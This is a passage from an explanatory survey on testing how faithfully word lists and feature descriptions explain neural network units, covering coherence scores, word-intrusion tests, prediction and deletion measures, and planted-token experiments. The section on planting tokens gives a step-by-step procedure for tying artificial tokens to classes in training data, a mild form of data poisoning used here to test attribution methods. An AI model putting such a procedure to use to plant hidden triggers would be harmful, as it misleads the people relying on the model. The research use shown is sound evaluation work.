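The sparse model scored highest on all three collections, though the difference on the New York Times was tiny. The score depends heavily on the number of hidden units, so the researchers gave the models the same number, but they chose the one that suited the sparse model. On CiteULike this was 194 units, while the fully connected model predicted new documents best with 60. The comparison is fairer on the NIPS papers, where the models had 112 units and the fully connected model's best number was 110. The sparse model's score there was 12% higher.

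A model can get better at predicting new documents without its word lists becoming more coherent. On CiteULike, pruning lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 913 to 584, but the coherence score of its lists fell slightly.

Averaging over pairs also hides the structure of a list. If ten words form two unrelated groups of five, with a similarity of 0.4 within each group and 0 between them, the score is 0.18. Ten loosely related words with a similarity of 0.18 for every pair get the same score, although they have no clear subject and the first list has two.

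Another weakness is that opposites such as "steady" and "unsteady" probably have similar vectors, so a list that mixes them could score well even if one word raises the unit's output and the other lowers it. The paper didn't compare its scores with people's judgements.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

The word-intrusion test measures the coherence of a unit's top words. An experimenter adds a word from elsewhere, shuffles the list, and asks people to find the intruder. Most people would pick "hockey" from "wheat, harvest, barley, corn, hockey". If the other four words had nothing in common, people would have to guess, and about one in five would be right. Participants don't have to name a subject, so an imaginative reader who can find a theme in any list has no advantage.

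Chang and others introduced the test for topic models in 2009. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose adapted it to sparse autoencoder features from a small language model. They replaced the words with short excerpts, because many features respond to several tokens in a passage. Each trial showed four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, with some tokens highlighted in each.

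People found the intruder in 65% of trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With excerpts that activated the features most strongly, they found it in 78%. Paulo and Belrose then used correlation to measure how well automatic methods agreed with people about which of 56 features were easy to recognise, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Automatic method | Correlation with human accuracy |
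|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the same test | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash does the same test | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B does the same test | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B does the same test | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the excerpts' vectors | 0.48 |

On a smaller set of features, the correlation between two people was 0.87, so the best language models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. But the human participants were the researchers themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature. With 15 trials, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. This noise probably lowered all the correlations.

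The vector method resembles the 2016 coherence score, but its low correlation doesn't apply directly to that score, because the vector method compared whole excerpts and used a small model that could not reliably identify which tokens were highlighted. The low correlation is still a reason to check vector-based scores against human judgments before relying on them.

The intruder must also be something the unit doesn't respond to. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a similar test for features of a model that predicts protein structures. In 5.8% of the trials, the feature was active somewhere in the supposed intruder. For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials, and the feature passed the paper's threshold for interpretability only when those 22 were excluded. With word lists, an experimenter can avoid this problem by checking that the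 intruder's weight into the unit is near zero.

Unit E's top words are about grain, so people would find the intruder every time. The test would therefore not reveal the problem with this unit.

### Predicting when a unit is active

A faithful description of a unit should let someone predict its output. Brockmeier, Mu and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Tuned Descriptive Document Clustering using a Predictive Network*, proposed this standard for groups of similar documents. They describe each group by a few words, train a logistic regression that uses only those words, and measure how well it predicts which documents belong to the group. They choose the number of words with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accurate predictions and penalises each additional word.

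The same method would work for a hidden unit if the group consisted of the documents that activate it. However, Brockmeier and colleagues allow only words whose presence indicates membership in the group, so that a group of book reviews isn't described as "not movie". This rule makes descriptions easier to read, but it would exclude "oil" from a description of unit A in the toy network, even though "oil" switches the unit off in some grain stories.

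#### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Several measures of prediction give misleading results. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table compares four descriptions of the unit. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

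| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

"Animal" gets a perfect score if an experimenter looks only at the pictures that activate the unit, and "dog" and "cat" do if the experimenter looks only at the pictures that fit the description. Only the overlap between the two sets of pictures singles out "pet". A common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits them. This check corresponds to the first column, so it can't detect a description that is too broad.

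Unit E has the opposite problem. All 50 articles that contain a listed word activate the unit, so the second measure is 100%. The first measure and the overlap are both 12%, which shows that the list leaves out most of what the unit responds to.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by spoiling correct descriptions. In one test, they randomly removed half of the labels that marked where a concept was present and checked whether the score fell. The only measures that passed both this test and another with extra labels were overlap, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. They consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

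*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that two other kinds of test have complementary weaknesses. In one, a language model writes new texts from a description, and the experimenter checks whether they activate the feature. A description that is too broad does badly on this test, but one that is slightly too narrow does well. In the other, a language model judges whether the description fits texts known to activate the feature. This penalises descriptions that are too narrow more than those that are slightly too broad.

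#### Four scores for one description

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine several tests of this kind for features of language models:

- Clarity: do texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do?
- Responsiveness: do existing texts that contain the described concept activate it more than texts that don't?
- Purity: are the texts that activate it most strongly limited to that concept?
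- Steering: does changing the feature's activation make the model write about the concept more often?

They call the last score faithfulness, but it covers only the feature's effect on what the model writes.

One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated the feature most strongly contained the word. Clarity was low because sentences about ordinary belts didn't activate it. A list of single words can easily fail to show that a feature responds to a phrase, though this problem doesn't arise in a bag-of-words network.

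Puri and colleagues also compared written descriptions with two kinds of description derived from words. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2.

| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with high tf-idf values | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens the feature promotes in the output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
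| Published descriptions (Neuronpedia) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| New descriptions written by a language model | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The new written descriptions best predicted activations, while the promoted tokens best predicted the effect on the output. This is as expected, because the promoted tokens come from a feature's outgoing weights and contain no information about what activates it. Someone who measured only steering would choose the descriptions with the lowest clarity.

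Earlier studies often relied on a single score, the correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from its description. In a set of feature descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and their purity was lower than average.

All these results also depend on the language model that does the rating. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for most of the work. Its ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o on 93% of texts without the concept, but only 79% of texts that clearly expressed it.

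### Rebuilding the classifier from its lists

Experimenters can also test all of a network's word lists together by building a simple classifier from the listed words alone and comparing its performance with the network's. *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* did this in 2019 with convolutional networks that label film reviews as positive or negative.

*Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* reduced each filter to the words with the highest dot products. A filter that covers one word at a time became a set of words, which counted as present if any of them occurred in the review. Filters covering several neighbouring words became either sets of phrases, with a listed word required at every position, or separate sets of single words.

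The paper then tried two kinds of classifier, one rule-based and one linear. The rule-based classifier labelled a review by whether more of the sets found in it belonged to filters with positive or negative outgoing weights. The linear classifier used the same sets but learned a new weight for each from labelled reviews. The table shows accuracy for networks whose widest filters span one to five words.

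| Widest filter | Network | Rules, phrases | Rules, single words | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 2 words | 85.9% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| 3 words | 87.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| 4 words | 87.7% | 81.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| 5 words | 87.8% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 85.9% |

With filters of three to five words, the linear classifier is 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points less accurate than the network, although the paper concludes that it fully recovers the network's performance. With one-word filters, it is 2.8 points more accurate than the network, a gain that cannot come from describing the network well. The linear classifier learned from the labels, so its accuracy shows that the listed words are useful for judging film reviews, but not that the network uses them in the same way.

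The rules are a stricter test because they take only the sign of each filter's outgoing weight from the network and involve no further training. They match the network closely when its filters cover single words, but fall 5.8 points short when the filters cover up to five. The paper acknowledges that neither way of interpreting the wider filters is entirely correct.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar predictions either. Two classifiers that are right on 83.4% and 83.0% of reviews could disagree on as few as 0.4% of reviews or as many as 33.6%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Counting how often they agree, as Hechtlinger did with averaged gradients, measures faithfulness more directly. It is also useful to compare against a classifier built from randomly chosen words of similar frequency, since a long enough list of almost any words will predict the label to some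 extent.

About 60% of the words also appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words, and for more than 99% of these, the sign of the network's weight matched the dictionary. This suggests that the words are coherent and fit what people would expect, but the dictionary contains no information about the network.

### Removing the listed words

Deletion tests check a word list against a single prediction. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) names two widely used measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction's score drops when all the listed words are deleted at once, and sufficiency is how much of the score remains when only those words are kept.

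The unconstrained toy network gives "wheat harvest said" a score of 3.6. The table shows what happens with three possible lists.

| Listed words | Score without them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| wheat | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| wheat, harvest | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| said | 3.5 | −0.1 |

Both measures favour "wheat, harvest".

#### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection is that a text with many words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may be erratic. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a film review containing the words "The beautiful images and solemn words". A classifier gave it a 99% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with a placeholder lowered the probability to 72%. Replacing all the remaining words except "words" raised it to 95%, even though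 almost no text was left.

Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing words in order of importance until the predicted class changed. Fidelity is 1 minus the average share of words replaced, so it is high when replacing a few words changes the class. If the class never changes, the text counts as needing all its words replaced. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a closely related model, on toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments.

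| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score on the original comments | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| Comments whose class never changed | 9% | 86% |

The models classify the comments almost equally well, and the researchers ranked the words with the same method. The gap in fidelity comes mainly from the comments whose class never changed. Among the others, these figures imply that RoBERTa changed its prediction after about 16% of the words and BERT after about 67%, which reverses the comparison. This shows how little can be learned from the overall score, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa has the better explanations, because the two groups of comments are very different in size.

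About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A model is therefore usually right to keep classifying the comment as harmless, but it gets a low score for doing so. The constrained toy network has the same problem. It classifies an empty document as an oil story, with a score of −1.0, so removing words from an oil story can never change its class.

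Crothers and colleagues conclude that these tests are suitable for comparing several explanations of one model, but not for comparing how interpretable different models are. This matters when comparing constrained with unconstrained networks, because the two may treat nearly empty documents very differently.

### Planting a token with a known role

All the tests so far lack a known correct answer. Experimenters can create one by planting a token, which means deliberately tying an artificial token to a class. For a bag-of-words network, the procedure could be:

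1. Choose two new tokens, one for each class.
2. Copy some training documents, insert one of the tokens into each copy, and label the copy with that token's class, whatever its other words suggest.
3. Train the network on the original documents and the copies.
4. Insert the tokens into new documents and confirm that the predictions follow them.
5. Check whether each listing method ranks the tokens first.

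Step 4 is essential. If the network ignores a token, a method that ranks it low is correct.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a protocol of this kind to compare methods that rank the words in a single text. Existing methods had given them contradictory results. In one film review, one method ranked the name "eastwood" as the most important word, while two others ranked it as the least important.

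They used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each by 20% with altered texts. They tested three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the class. In the second, the token determines the class only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the class, and a bag-of-words network could not learn this shortcut.

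The researchers confirmed that their networks, BERT and an LSTM, used the shortcuts. On new texts in which only the planted tokens indicated the label, every network classified at least 99.7% correctly. Networks trained without the planted tokens classified 50% correctly, the same as guessing. Planting the tokens lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The table shows how often each method put the planted tokens at the top of its ranking in long film reviews. With two planted tokens, a score of 50% could mean that the method always finds one and misses the other.

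| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 100% | 50% | 99% | 87% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 35% | 59% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 71% | 99% | 62% |
| LIME | 100% | 66% | 99% | 77% |

Gradient times input is the dot product of a word's gradient and its vector. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient instead, computed as the input changes step by step from a neutral text to the real one. LIME masks random sets of words, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model to them.

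All four methods found the single token perfectly in the LSTM, but none reliably found both tokens when the shortcut needed two. The best method also depended on the network. Gradient length worked very well for BERT on all three collections, although some researchers had dismissed it because it is never negative. For the LSTM, however, gradient length found the single token in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments.

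The results also depended on the neutral text chosen for integrated gradients. This text can consist of zeros or of mask tokens, which BERT uses in place of hidden words. Switching from zeros to mask tokens in BERT raised the success rate for one token in the long reviews from 59% to 99%. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

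#### Planted tokens and lists for hidden units

Bastings and colleagues ranked words within texts, not by their weights into hidden units. Their test is harder to apply to word lists for hidden units because a network can spread a planted token's effect over many units. Suppose each of ten units has an outgoing weight of 1, a weight of 0.5 for the planted token, and a weight of 0.8 for each of two words that no other unit responds to. The token ranks third for every unit, so lists of each unit's top two words would omit it. But in a document that activates all ten units, the token raises the score by 5.0, while any other word raises it by 0.8. An experimenter should therefore also rank words by their total effect on the score before concluding that a listing method has failed.

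#### Penalising the use of planted words

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) instead used planted words to test whether they could stop a network from using words it should ignore. They added "text" to positive sentences from film reviews and "video" to negative ones, then trained an LSTM. A second version used "the" and "a" to indicate the class, and a third used "she" and "he".

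During training, they penalised the network whenever an importance score for these words differed from zero. The score came from contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output into a part due to chosen words and a part due to everything else. The table shows accuracy on test sentences in which the words no longer indicated the class.

| Words tied to the classes | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
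|---|---|---|
| text, video | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| the, a | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| she, he | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The figures for "she" and "he" cover only test sentences that contain one of these pronouns. The penalty improved accuracy in all three versions, which suggests that the importance score reflected at least part of the words' real effect, since lowering an unrelated score would probably not have helped. But Rieger and colleagues chose which words to penalise, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking words by importance would have revealed them. They also don't report the accuracy of a network trained without the planted words, so it isn't clear how much of the words' effect remained after the penalty.

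#### Obvious tokens and subtle cues

A method that misses an obvious planted token is unreliable for that kind of network. Finding the token is much weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because a token that always predicts the class should get an unusually large weight and so be easy to find. Natural cues are often phrases rather than single tokens. Bastings and colleagues mention that BERT can learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in film reviews, where "3" alone is a poor guide to the reviewer's opinion.

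Natural cues can also be weak. In a collection of 500 grain and 500 oil stories, a word that occurs in 60 grain stories and 40 oil stories would have a naive Bayes weight of about 0.4. By the earlier calculation, three or four of 200 noise tokens with the same overall frequency would have a higher weight by chance. A list could therefore rank the planted token first and still place this word below several meaningless tokens.

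Experimenters can measure this limit by planting tokens of different strengths. One token might occur in its class 95% of the time, another 75% and another 60%, all equally frequent overall. The weakest token that a method consistently ranks above the noise tokens shows roughly how weak a single-word cue the method can detect in that network.
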